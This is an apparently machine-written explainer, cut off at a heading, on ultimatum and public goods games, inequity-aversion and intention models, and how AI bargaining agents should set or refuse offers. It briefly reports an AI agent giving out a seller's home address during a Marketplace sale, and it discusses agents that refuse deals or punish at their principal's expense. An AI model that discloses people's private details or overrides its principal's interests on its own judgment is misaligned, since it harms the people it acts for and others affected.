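# How AI agents should respond to human fairness norms and costly punishment

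## The games, the punishments and the choices an AI agent faces

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives an AI agent 100 dollars, and the agent proposes how to divide it with a stranger. If the stranger accepts, each takes the proposed share, but if the stranger refuses, both get nothing. Since the early 1980s, economists have used this and a few related games to study fairness norms (shared expectations about how people should divide a gain) and costly punishment (giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce that of someone who behaved unfairly). For example, a stranger who refuses an offer of 10 dollars gives up that money to deprive the agent of 90.

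AI agents, programs that take actions as well as answer questions, now deal with strangers outside the laboratory too. Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address*, reported that Meta's Muse AI arranged a Facebook Marketplace sale and gave out the seller's pickup address. The buyer then turned up unexpectedly at the seller's home. As in most bargaining by agents, a program made commitments to one person on behalf of another, who had to live with them, though nobody in this case refused an unfair price.

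### The rules

In the ultimatum game, the proposer makes an offer and the responder accepts or rejects it. The 100 dollars is the surplus, the total gain available to the two players only if they agree. A responder's minimum acceptable offer is the smallest share they will accept. An offer that gives the responder more than half is hyper-fair.

In the dictator game, the first player again divides a sum, but the second player cannot reject the division. Experimenters use the game to separate generosity from fear of rejection as motives for giving.

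The public goods game moves from two people to a group. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide at the same time how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. So a player earns:

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four)

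A player who contributes one token to the project gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Each player ends with 32 if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end with 24 each and the free rider with 44.

Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage, in which players see what each of the others contributed and can assign them punishment points. Each point removes a tenth of the target's earnings from the first stage. The punisher pays 1 token for one point, 2 for two, 4 for three, and up to 30 for ten. In the example above, if each of the three contributors pays 1 token to assign one point, the free rider's earnings fall from 44 to 30.8, which is less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing.

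These are cases of second-party punishment, where someone hurt by the unfair act pays to punish it. In third-party punishment, an observer who lost nothing pays instead. A common laboratory version adds an observer to the dictator game. The dictator has 100 points and may transfer up to half of them to a recipient who has none. The observer starts with 50 points, and each point the observer spends takes three from the dictator.

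Players in a public goods game can spend tokens to punish anyone, not just free riders. Researchers call it antisocial punishment when the target contributed generously.

### What purely self-interested players would do

Suppose all players care only about their own money, can reason ahead, and know the others are the same. Backward induction, the standard method for games with stages, starts at the last decision and works back to the first.

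In the ultimatum game, the responder moves last and chooses between the offer and nothing. One dollar is better than nothing, so the responder accepts it. The proposer can foresee this and offers one dollar, or zero if the responder would accept despite being indifferent. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the split, so the dictator gives nothing.

Many other splits are also Nash equilibria of the ultimatum game, meaning pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If the responder will refuse anything under 40, the proposer does best to offer exactly 40, and the responder has no reason to change either. Backward induction rules out this outcome because the threat to refuse is not credible. A self-interested responder who was actually offered 39 would take it. This argument assumes that the responder is free to choose once the offer arrives. If an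 agent's instructions fix a minimum in advance and the proposer knows about it, the threat may work even though nobody involved cares about fairness.

The same reasoning applies to the public goods game. Fehr and Gächter's subjects knew that they would play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, punishing costs tokens and brings nothing back, so self-interested players don't punish. Without a threat of punishment, they don't contribute either, because a player loses 0.6 tokens on each token contributed. Nothing done in round nine can change round ten, so they play round nine as if it were the last, and the same holds for every earlier round. They therefore contribute nothing and punish no one in all ten rounds. A self-interested third-party observer likewise keeps all 50 points, because punishing would bring nothing back.

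People don't play these games as pure self-interest would predict. In the ultimatum game, proposers typically offer around 40 percent of the money, and responders often refuse offers below about 30 percent. Fehr and Gächter's subjects paid to punish free riders they had almost no chance of meeting again.

### What makes a pattern of behaviour a norm

One explanation is that people bring norms into the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives a definition from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first is that enough others in the relevant group follow it in situations of this kind (an empirical expectation), and the second is that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Those others may be ready to punish people who break the norm, but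 one can exist even if they are not.

The conditions exclude habits and conventions. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but not because others do, so it is a habit. Putting the fork to the left of the plate is a convention, because once others do it, doing the same is in one's own interest. A norm of fair division is harder to follow, because the proposer must give up money they could perhaps have kept.

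The same entry gives a rival to Bicchieri's definition, from Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors. They count a principle as a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know this. Their definition leaves out how members actually behave and emphasizes their ability to hold one another to account.

The two definitions lead to different conclusions when newcomers behave differently. If half the proposers in a market were agents that offered 5 percent, the fairness norm would survive under Brennan's definition as long as people still disapproved of such offers and knew that others did too. Under Bicchieri's, the norm would be at risk, because people who divided fairly on condition that others did so would notice that many don't. The encyclopedia gives the example of an honest community that a large group of thieves moves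 into. Residents stop expecting honesty, and then lose their reason to be honest. Bicchieri's definition seems more useful for judging the effect of agents, since it connects what agents do to what people will do next.

An experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that how fairly people act depends heavily on whether others can see what they chose. Proposers in an ultimatum game could choose an even split of 10 dollars, a split of 8 for themselves and 2 for the responder, or a coin flip between those two. Most players believed that most participants regarded both the even split and the coin flip as fair. Proposers chose the coin flip most often when responders knew it was an option and could see when it had been chosen. When responders could not tell whether an 8–2 split had come from the coin or from the proposer, 8–2 became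 the most frequent choice. Like those responders, someone who gets an offer from an AI agent often can't tell how it was chosen, whether by the owner, the program or a pricing rule.

### Who pays for punishment

Punishment can sustain a norm, but it is itself a kind of public good. In the earlier example of three contributors and a free rider, a contributor who spends one token on punishment ends the round with 23 tokens, while one who leaves the punishing to the other two ends with 24. But two punishment points only bring the free rider down to 35.2 tokens, so free-riding is profitable again. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. Everyone gains when somebody punishes, but each person would rather somebody else paid for it.

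People might punish norm violators because others would punish them for failing to do so. Theorists call such rules meta-norms. The standard objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that somebody has to enforce the meta-norm as well, which raises the same problem again. Evolutionary explanations face a similar difficulty. Ozaki and Ihara write in *Coevolution of Third-Party Punishment and Punishment Reputation Dependency* that if punishing is costly, the adaptive course for any individual is not to punish. Cooperators who never punish do slightly better than those who do, so punishers should dwindle over time.

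Yet some societies do sustain punishment. Among the Turkana of Kenya, informal sanctions by peers keep up participation in dangerous warfare with other ethnic groups. For *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, Mathew (2017) asked Turkana subjects to react to imaginary cases. They expressed punitive feelings towards people who failed to punish, and also towards people who punished irresponsibly. Reacting to an imaginary case demands less than imposing a real sanction, so this is better evidence that the meta-norm exists than that people will make sacrifices to enforce it. Sanctions may not always require a sacrifice, however. In a 2004 model by Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd, cooperators help one another and withhold help from shirkers, at no loss to themselves. A comment in *Nature*, *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, questioned whether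 the model settled the matter.

An AI agent that accepts every positive offer is a second-order free rider. It gets decent offers partly because other responders refuse bad ones, and each bad offer it accepts gives proposers a reason to make another.

### Four positions

An agent in these games may make an offer, receive one, have the option to punish, or face punishment. What each role involves depends on whom the agent acts for and who the other players are.

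Some agents act for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf they bargain. Others act for no one, as when a researcher has a language model play for points that nobody will spend. A model that rejects 10 points out of 100 in such an experiment gives up nothing that anyone wanted, so the rejection is evidence of how the model behaves there but poor evidence of what it would do with somebody's money.

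The other side may be a person or another agent. If it is a person, that person is the counterparty, and the agent does not answer to them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, draws a similar distinction. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Other people's interests also count, but Claude is not bound by their instructions. The document also mentions Claude negotiating for one person with a different AI agent that represents another.

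An agent that makes an offer to a person on behalf of a principal has to guess what the person will refuse, and a wrong guess loses the principal the whole deal. If the agent has no principal, nobody on its side loses anything when it makes a person a generous offer. Two agents bargaining with each other face a different problem, which Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, sums up as "Same fairness rule, different posterior, no trade" (a posterior is an estimate revised using data). Suppose an item costs the seller 40, and both agents have instructions to split the surplus equally. The seller's agent estimates that the item is worth 100 to the buyer and asks for 70. The buyer's agent estimates that it is worth 60, so it considers 50 the equal split and refuses. Both agents followed the same rule, but they missed a trade that would have left both sides better off.

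An agent that receives an offer cannot always tell whether it is unfair or reflects an honest difference in estimates. When the offer is plainly unfair, refusing it costs the principal money. Unlike a human responder who turns down 10 dollars on principle, the agent gives up someone else's money, and the principal may not agree with the refusal.

The same worry is stronger for an agent that could punish as a third party, because the principal would then be paying to correct a wrong done to strangers. Taking points from an agent that acts for no one hurts nobody, and it can deter only if the program or the people who run it adjust in response. If the punished agent has a principal, the principal bears the loss and may not have known what the agent was offering.

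When a person rejects an AI agent's offer, the agent's principal gets nothing. The agent may offer more next time, hold firm or retaliate, but it has to choose without knowing for certain what the person objected to. Antisocial punishment makes the objection even harder to infer, because people sometimes punish generous players too.

### Three aims

The question, then, is which policy in these four positions serves the principal, treats the counterparty properly and keeps useful norms alive.

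Xie cites two field experiments on pricing. In one, prices that a machine-learning system tailored to each customer raised expected profit by 19 percent over the best single price and cut consumers' total surplus by 23 percent, although more than 60 percent of customers paid less. In the other, customers who had recently paid more for an item and then saw it at a deeper discount ordered 14.8 percent less over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the firm's best customers. The experiments covered different markets, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. But a seller's agent that considers only the first result could lose its principal a good deal of money later, and restraint in pricing may serve the principal better when customers buy repeatedly.

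One-off dealings are harder because the principal's interests can conflict with other people's. An agent offered 10 dollars out of 100 by someone its principal will never meet again serves the principal by accepting. Refusing would mostly benefit future responders, who are not its principals. When the agent makes the offer, the principal's interests conflict with the counterparty's. Anthropic asks Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. This rules out lying about the size of the surplus, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should offer 10 dollars to a tired or desperate person when it has correctly worked out that they will accept.

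Some norms are not useful and don't deserve support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Klaus Abbink and colleagues in which peer punishment kept inefficient norms in place. Such punishment may also explain how duelling and honour killings can persist. An AI agent that punished every departure from local custom would help keep such practices going.

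## Models of why people reject, and the offers they imply

An agent that makes an offer has to predict whether the responder will refuse it. Economists have several models of refusal, which differ over whether the responder objects to the smaller share itself, the intention behind the offer, or the breach of a norm. When two people bargain, all three grounds for objection are usually present. A person who offers 10 dollars out of 100 gives the other the smaller share, does so on purpose, and breaks a norm of fair division. A machine's offer can give the responder some of these grounds without the others, and then the models imply different offers.

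### Disliking being behind

The best-known model comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They assumed that some people are inequity averse, meaning that they dislike unequal outcomes, and usually dislike them more when behind than when ahead. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the first player's utility is:

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

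Here α is the utility a player loses for each dollar they are behind, and β is the utility they lose for each dollar they are ahead. The model requires β to be at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. A player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. α has no upper limit. A person with α = 1 will give up a dollar if a richer opponent loses two dollars as a result, and a person with α = 4 will give up a dollar if the opponent loses only $1.25.

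The minimum acceptable offer follows in a few steps. Call the whole surplus 1 and the offer s, with s below one half. A responder who accepts gets s while the proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s and has a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is equal, and gives a utility of 0. So the responder accepts when:

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, or s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

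Even a mild dislike of getting less than the proposer produces a substantial rejection threshold. A responder with α = 1/3 rejects offers below 20 percent, and one with α = 0.75 rejects offers below 30 percent. The threshold stays below half however large α becomes, so everyone in the model accepts an equal split.

Researchers can also rearrange the formula as α = s/(1 − 2s) to estimate α from the lowest offer a person accepts. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for language models, using the lowest offer that each accepted more than half the time. It puts typical human values at about 0.6 to 1.0. The games used whole-number offers from sums of 2 to 10, so the measurement is coarse for small sums. With a sum of 2, the only offer between nothing and everything is an equal split, where the formula has no finite value.

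### The offer that pays best

People differ in α, so a proposer can't be sure that a low offer will be accepted. To fit the results of many ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have α = 0 and accept any offer, 30 percent have α = 0.5 and reject less than a quarter of the money, 30 percent have α = 1 and reject less than a third, and 10 percent have α = 4 and reject less than four ninths.

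A proposer that cares only about money and knows these proportions, but not which kind of responder it faces, needs to consider only four offers. Any offer between two thresholds costs more than the lower one, and no more responders accept it. The only change in the last two columns of the table is the assumption that a machine's offer offends the α = 1 group more than a person's would, so that the group behaves as if it had α = 4.

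| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responders who accept | Expected share | Responders who accept, after the change | Expected share, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 60% | 0.45 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 90% | 0.60 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 4/9 | 5/9 | 100% | 0.56 | 100% | 0.56 |

With the original proportions, the proposer offers a third and loses one deal in ten. After the change, four responders in ten would reject a third, and the best offer rises to four ninths.

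An agent loses about 0.04 of the surplus if it offers four ninths when a third would have been best, but about 0.16 if it offers a third when people have become more likely to reject low offers. So it should offer four ninths if it thinks there is more than about a 22 percent chance that the change is real. A principal who dislikes risk has a further reason to prefer four ninths, since nobody in the model refuses it.

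Proposers who dislike being ahead offer more even with the original proportions. Offering a third gives them a utility of 0.60 − 0.30β, and offering four ninths gives 0.556 − 0.111β, so they prefer to offer four ninths when β is above 0.235. When β is above 0.5, they offer half.

The calculation depends on Fehr and Schmidt's proportions, and other data give a different answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and AI, quotes one set of human acceptance rates for a sum of 10 dollars in *Ultimatum Game* (2016). Responders accepted 5 dollars 96 percent of the time, 4 dollars 79 percent, 3 dollars 45 percent, 2 dollars 27 percent and 1 dollar 20 percent. Offering those people 4 dollars earns the proposer 4.74 dollars on average, and offering 5 earns 4.80, so the equal split is slightly better. Under Fehr and Schmidt's proportions, 90 percent would accept 4 dollars instead of 79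 percent, which would make it clearly the best whole-dollar offer. An agent with acceptance data from its own market should use that instead.

The proportions came from ultimatum games, so the model has to be tested on other games. In one such game, a single proposer faces several responders and needs only one of them to accept. No responder can prevent an unequal outcome by refusing, because someone else may accept, so even people who hate being behind have little reason to refuse. If at least one responder has α = 0, the only equilibrium offer is zero. With five responders drawn from the assumed population, the chance of having at least one such responder is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. In an experiment with groups of this size, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept zero by the last round.

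In a market that mixes people and AI agents, an agent that accepts any positive offer has the same effect as the responder with α = 0. If it competes with people for the same deal, they can no longer protect themselves by refusing low offers.

The model also fits public goods games with punishment fairly well. It implies that about 61 percent of randomly drawn groups of four can sustain full contributions, because they include people who dislike being behind so much that they will punish free riders. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite, roughly 80 percent of subjects contributed fully. The model does worse on the dictator game, where it predicts that everyone gives either nothing or half. In one experiment, 60 percent gave something in between.

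### Shares, averages and wording

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, built a similar model in which people care about their own payoff and their relative standing, meaning their share of everything the group receives. For any given payoff, people are happiest with an equal share. With two players, the predictions are usually close to those of Fehr and Schmidt, but they differ in some cases.

A later handbook survey by Fehr and Schmidt describes a test, suggested by the economist Colin Camerer, for which the two models predict different choices. Rejecting an offer shrinks both payoffs to a tenth instead of to zero. A responder offered 20 out of 100 can accept, which leaves the proposer with 80, or reject, which gives the responder 2 and the proposer 8. The responder's share is a fifth either way, so Ockenfels and Bolton's model predicts that responders always accept. In Fehr and Schmidt's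 model, rejecting cuts the gap in payoffs from 60 to 6, so anyone with α above 1/3 rejects.

The models also make different predictions about groups. In the earlier public goods example, three contributors ended with 24 tokens each and the free rider with 44. A contributor who only wants to raise their share of the total can do so by taking tokens from anyone, including another contributor. The share-based model therefore gives them no reason to single out the free rider, even though most punishers do. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, players compare themselves with each person separately, so they punish the one who is ahead.

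Both models depend only on payoffs, so they leave out other influences on whether people punish. *Costly Punishment in the Ultimatum Game Evokes Moral Concern* reports experiments that presented the same costly punishment either as rejecting an offer or as reducing a payoff. People had more moral qualms about reducing a payoff and did it less. If only payoffs mattered, the wording should have made no difference. Lesorogol, Marlowe and colleagues (2009) tested inequality aversion on three bargaining games in 15 societies. Most of its predictions held, but some departures suggested that uncertainty and a wish for revenge also affected behavior.

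### What the other side meant

Revenge needs somebody to blame. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, proposed that people help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind, and that they judge kindness by what the other person could have done instead. He measured it like this:

kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

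The equitable payoff is the midpoint between the most and the least that the other person could have given without wasting anything. Suppose a proposer divides 100 and expects the responder to accept any offer. The proposer could have given anything from 0 to 100, so the equitable payoff is 50, and an offer of 20 has a kindness of (20 − 50)/100 = −0.3.

A player's utility is then:

own money + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

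Accepting the 20 dollars is neither kind nor unkind, because it is the only choice that wastes nothing. The responder's utility from accepting is therefore the value of 20 dollars minus 0.3. Rejecting is as unkind as possible, with a kindness of −1, which makes the second term zero. So the responder rejects if 20 dollars is worth less to them than 0.3 units of utility.

In this model, kindness has fixed limits and money doesn't, so fairness matters less as the stakes grow. Rabin expected most people to refuse 10 cents out of a dollar but to accept 1 million dollars out of 10 million. Experiments haven't yet shown much of this effect at stakes that experimenters can afford. In an Indonesian experiment with a sum worth three months of the subjects' income, 57 percent of offers were still between 40 and 50 percent of the sum. But these offers reflect what proposers feared would be rejected,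 and they may have been too cautious.

Rabin's model is a poor tool for setting prices. It adds dollars to a number that has no units, so changing the currency changes the prediction. It also allows many equilibria, including some in which proposers offer more than half. *Understanding Social Preferences* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) later corrected part of the account, reporting that people's sacrifices to help others are mostly just as large when nobody has been kind to them first. This correction concerns rewards and leaves open the idea that people refuse offers to punish bad intentions.

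### What the norm requires

Norm-based models start from the rule that people think applies. In a simple version, a responder loses k units of utility for every dollar by which an offer falls short of the norm n:

utility of accepting = s − k × (n − s), so the responder accepts when s ≥ kn/(1 + k)

If the norm is an equal split (n = 0.5) and k = 2α, this threshold is the same as Fehr and Schmidt's, so ordinary ultimatum games can't distinguish the two models. Their predictions differ when people think another rule applies. With k = 2, for instance, a responder rejects offers below a third if the norm is an equal split, but accepts anything above about 13 percent if the norm gives the responder only 20 percent.

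Wording can change which rule people have in mind. Bicchieri and Zhang (2012), in *An embarrassment of riches*, point out that people share less when an experimenter presents a game as a market. People also differ in how much they care about rules in general. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, measured this in a separate task with money at stake and found that it was related to how the same people played ultimatum, dictator, trust and public goods games. This supports treating k as a trait people bring to the game.

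*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) considers a different moral motive, in which players give some weight to how they would fare if the other player used the same strategy. Such players may offer the responder something even if neither player minds getting less than the other.

### When the proposer is a machine

Suppose a program in an experiment offers a person 20 out of 100. It has no principal, so nobody receives the other 80.

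In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the prediction depends on whether the person counts the program's 80 as somebody's income. If they don't, nobody is ahead of them and they should accept any positive offer. If they still compare themselves with the program's score, they refuse under the same conditions as with a human proposer. The model doesn't specify whom people compare themselves with. Ockenfels and Bolton's model leaves a similar question open, because a player's share depends on what counts towards the total.

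In Rabin's model, a program without intentions can't be unkind, so its kindness is zero and the person takes the money. The person also accepts when a human proposer had no other offer to make. On a norm-based account, the person accepts the program's offer if they think fair division is a rule only for people, but may refuse if they think it applies to anyone or anything that divides a sum.

Now suppose the program acts for a seller who keeps the 80. In the outcome-based models, this is the same as an offer from the seller, because the buyer is behind by 60 no matter who wrote the message.

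In an intention-based model, it matters who chose the price. If the seller told the program to ask for 80, the seller is responsible for the unkind offer. If the seller only asked for a good price and the program chose 80, blame is harder to assign, because a two-player model doesn't include a third party that makes the decision. A buyer who thinks the seller could easily have set a limit may still hold them responsible. Norms would usually bind the seller whether or not they delegate, but if an automated offer looks like a shop's posted price, as it may, the buyer may apply a market rule instead.

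Evidence from randomly chosen offers suggests that responders care about both payoffs and intentions. In an experiment by Sally Blount, responders would accept less when they knew that chance had set the offer, but some still refused unequal offers. In a model by Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher, described in Fehr and Schmidt's handbook survey, players give inequality less weight when the other side had no choice, but they still react to it.

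If people treat a machine somewhat like a random device, the best offer falls. Halving every α in the original population makes the thresholds 0, one sixth, one quarter and two fifths. A selfish proposer then does best by offering a quarter, which 90 percent accept, and expects to keep 0.675 of the surplus on average. The best offer in this model can therefore be a quarter, a third or four ninths, depending on how people feel about the machine.

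In *A taste for fairness*, Bicchieri objects to this kind of flexibility. If preferences change with the context, a model needs a rule linking contexts to preferences to predict behaviour, and she writes that nobody has supplied one. Her objection applies to any agent that adjusts α because it is itself a machine, since the adjustment is a guess without experiments on machine proposers.

### A known readiness to refuse

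If proposers expect a responder to refuse 20 dollars, they may never offer so little. In a 2003 experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, responders played ultimatum games against a series of different proposers. In one condition proposers knew nothing about the responder, and in the other they could see all of the responder's earlier decisions. According to Fehr and Schmidt's survey, slightly more than 80 percent of the 72 responders raised the lowest offer they would accept when proposers could see their record, and they adjusted almost at once. People evidently understand that a reputation for refusing is valuable. But they also refuse low offers when their reputation can't be affected, so strategy is only part of the explanation.

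Yudkowsky makes a related argument without relying on repeated play. Under causal decision theory, the standard account, a responder considers only the effects of their choice, so they accept 1 dollar out of 10, as in backward induction. In what he calls logical decision theory, a responder also considers that the proposer may have predicted their decision. Refusing low offers then benefits the responder because it changes what a good predictor offers.

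The argument threatens to prove too much. A responder who predictably refuses anything under 9 dollars would get 9 from a proposer who simply makes the best of it. If both sides reason this way, each tries to commit first, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has derived a formal solution. His informal proposal is to pick a fair split and refuse worse offers just often enough that they don't pay. If the fair split is half, the responder accepts a smaller share s with a probability just under:

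0.5/(1 − s)

The proposer keeps 1 − s if the responder accepts, so on average they get just under 0.5, slightly less than they would get by offering half.

If the proposer offers 20 out of 100, the responder accepts with a probability just under 50/80, or 62.5 percent. The proposer then expects just under 50 and the responder about 12.5, so together they lose about 37.5 on average. Yudkowsky adds the small penalty by raising the fraction to the power 1.01, which lowers the acceptance rate to 62.2 percent and gives the proposer an expected 49.8, compared with a certain 50 from an equal split.

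The rule is milder than a flat refusal because, as *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes him, a low offer might be an honest mistake. If one side thinks 5 dollars is fair and the other thinks 4.99, two players who refuse anything less than fair would end up with nothing. The rule is also milder than human behaviour, since the people in the acceptance data above took 2 dollars out of 10 only 27 percent of the time.

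An agent that makes offers can apply the same idea to a responder with extreme demands. Yudkowsky suggests that if a robot is designed to refuse anything under 9 dollars out of 10, the agent should offer it 9 dollars with a probability of at most 55 percent. The robot's expected payoff is then less than 5 dollars, so its designer would have done better to build one that accepted an equal split.

The rule works only if the proposer knows about it. A stranger who doesn't will still offer 20, and the responder then gives up 7.5 in expectation without deterring anything. A single refusal doesn't reveal the rule, because it looks the same as a refusal in anger. An agent could publish its rule or build a visible record, but it would also have to convince proposers that it will really refuse at its principal's expense.

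The two sides also need roughly the same idea of what is fair. Suppose the responder thinks half is fair, while the proposer believes they deserve 60 because they did more of the work. The proposer offers 40, which the responder accepts about 83 percent of the time. On average they lose about 17 of the 100, though neither was trying to exploit the other.

Yudkowsky addressed such disagreements in an earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He proposed accepting less than one's fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than its fair share. This removes the reward for inventing a self-serving standard, but he assumes that each side has some way of working out what is fair. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that they regard as fair.

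One commenter on the earlier post proposed a less wasteful version, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. In the example, the responder would get 40 and the proposer 50, so together they would lose only 10. Another commenter objected that the proposer would get 50 no matter how much they conceded, so they would have no reason to be generous, and a little spite or error could leave the responder with almost nothing. A small penalty for unfairness avoids this problem. The ultimatum game doesn't allow the less wasteful version, since a responder can only accept or refuse the whole deal.

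Outside the laboratory, the responder may not know how much the proposer would gain. Suppose a buyer's agent values an item at 80 and the seller asks for 70. If the item cost the seller 60, both sides gain 10 and the agent should accept. If it cost 20, the seller takes 50 of the 60 available, and under the rule the agent should accept just under 60 percent of the time. The agent has to estimate the seller's cost to apply the rule, and a seller who knows this has a reason to exaggerate that cost.

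Another problem is that responders who accept too readily can make low offers profitable. Yudkowsky considers a responder who accepts 3 dollars out of 10 with a probability of 70 percent. The proposer then earns 4.90 dollars on average, slightly less than the 5 dollars from an even split. But if more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts such offers 90 percent of the time, and the proposer can't tell which ones are doves, offering 3 dollars earns more than an even split. If the doves always accept, this happens when they make up more than one responder in 21.

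If some responders accept any offer, the others have to refuse low offers more often. If 30 percent accept anything, as in Fehr and Schmidt's proportions, the rest must accept an offer of 20 out of 100 less than about 46 percent of the time, instead of 62.5 percent, to keep it from paying the proposer more than an even split. Each of them then expects about 9 from such an offer, while those who accept everything get the full 20.

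## Experiments with people: offers, rejections and paid punishment

The best offer depends on how often people refuse, and only experiments can measure that. The first ultimatum game experiment grew out of a grant of 1,000 German marks that the economist Werner Güth received through a workshop in 1977. Participants in earlier bargaining experiments usually sat face to face and talked freely, so attraction or prior acquaintance could affect the outcome. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that Güth wanted to avoid such influences and start with the simplest possible bargain, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

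### Ordinary sums

Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, had 21 proposers divide sums of between 4 and 10 marks. They offered 37 percent on average, and seven offered half. One responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4. The subjects played again a week later. According to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer then fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

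*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4 percent of the surplus, and responders refused 16.2 percent of offers. The refusal rate was low partly because most proposers were fairly generous. Güth and Kocher report that the share of responders who accept drops quickly towards zero when offers fall below 20 percent.

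Responders also refuse more often when they have to name a minimum acceptable offer before seeing the real one. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the refusal rate was about 13 percentage points higher in experiments that used this method. A principal who gives an agent a lowest acceptable price is also deciding in advance, and may set a stricter limit than they would keep to once they saw a real offer.

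Proposers give partly to avoid rejection. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, people give 28.3 percent of the money on average and 36 percent of them give nothing, according to a meta-analysis by Christoph Engel. Carpenter et al. (2005) ran the ultimatum and dictator games with the same sums. With 10 dollars to divide, subjects offered 45 percent in the ultimatum game and gave 33 percent in the dictator game. With 100 dollars, the figures were 41 and 25 percent. The risk of refusal therefore seems to add 12 to 16 percentage points to what people would give anyway, though these are rough estimates because each group had about 20 proposers.

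The money in these games is usually a windfall, which makes an equal split the obvious rule. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did. Hardly anyone split the money equally, and offers clustered around a third, in line with the ratio of the prices. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues gave the proposer's role to whoever did better on a quiz, and equal splits became less common there too. In a real sale, both sides have usually put in money or work, so an agent can't assume people will consider half the surplus fair.

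Real bargainers can also make counteroffers. In a 1985 experiment by Ken Binmore and colleagues, a responder who refused could propose a split of a quarter of the original sum. Backward induction predicts that the responder will get about a quarter in the first round, since that is the most they could get by refusing. The experimenters concluded that backward induction predicted behaviour reasonably well once people had a little practice. Güth and Tietz tried more extreme versions, in which a refusal shrank the sum to a tenth or to nine tenths. Backward induction predicts that one side will get only a tenth in both cases, but no pair agreed to such a split.

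### Larger sums

Rabin's model implies that fairness should matter less as the money grows. For responders, experiments with large enough sums bear this out.

Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, had people in Slovakia divide 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours of wages. Each subject played ten rounds with different anonymous partners. Responders refused 25.6 percent of offers below half when the sum was smallest, 16.0 percent at the middle sum and 13.6 percent at the largest. In the first round alone, the differences were not significant. Earlier experiments had mostly let people play once, which may be why they missed the effect of larger sums.

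Proposers in the Slovak experiment began with similar offers regardless of the sum at stake, but those playing for more money gradually offered less. Slonim and Roth attribute this to learning, since proposers who were rejected less often had less reason to stay generous.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues raised the stakes much further in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), an experiment in villages in northeast India. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, who later gave the same task to language models, describe the design in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026). The 916 participants divided sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. The instructions encouraged proposers to make low offers, because otherwise too few responders would have received one.

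According to the summary *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders refused more than a quarter of offers when the sum was about a month's income, but only one of 24 when it was about a year's income. The second figure is imprecise, since one refusal in 24 is compatible with a true rate as high as a fifth. The relevant evidence for most purchases an agent might handle comes from the smaller sums, where people often refuse.

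Offers change less than refusals do as stakes rise. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. The difference in offers between low and high stakes was 0.02 standard deviations in the ultimatum game, which is practically nothing, and 0.14 in the dictator game. Their explanation is that a proposer who would like to keep more of a large sum also loses more if the offer is refused, and so has more reason to avoid a refusal.

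Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were influenced much more by their share than by the amount. Around the average sum in their data, raising the sum by 48 percent reduced refusals only as much as raising the offer by one percentage point. For someone offered 40 dollars out of 100, the first change would add about 19 dollars to the offer and the second would add one. An agent trying to get a deal accepted would do well to mention the amount, but improving the share is far more effective.

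### How much the norm varies

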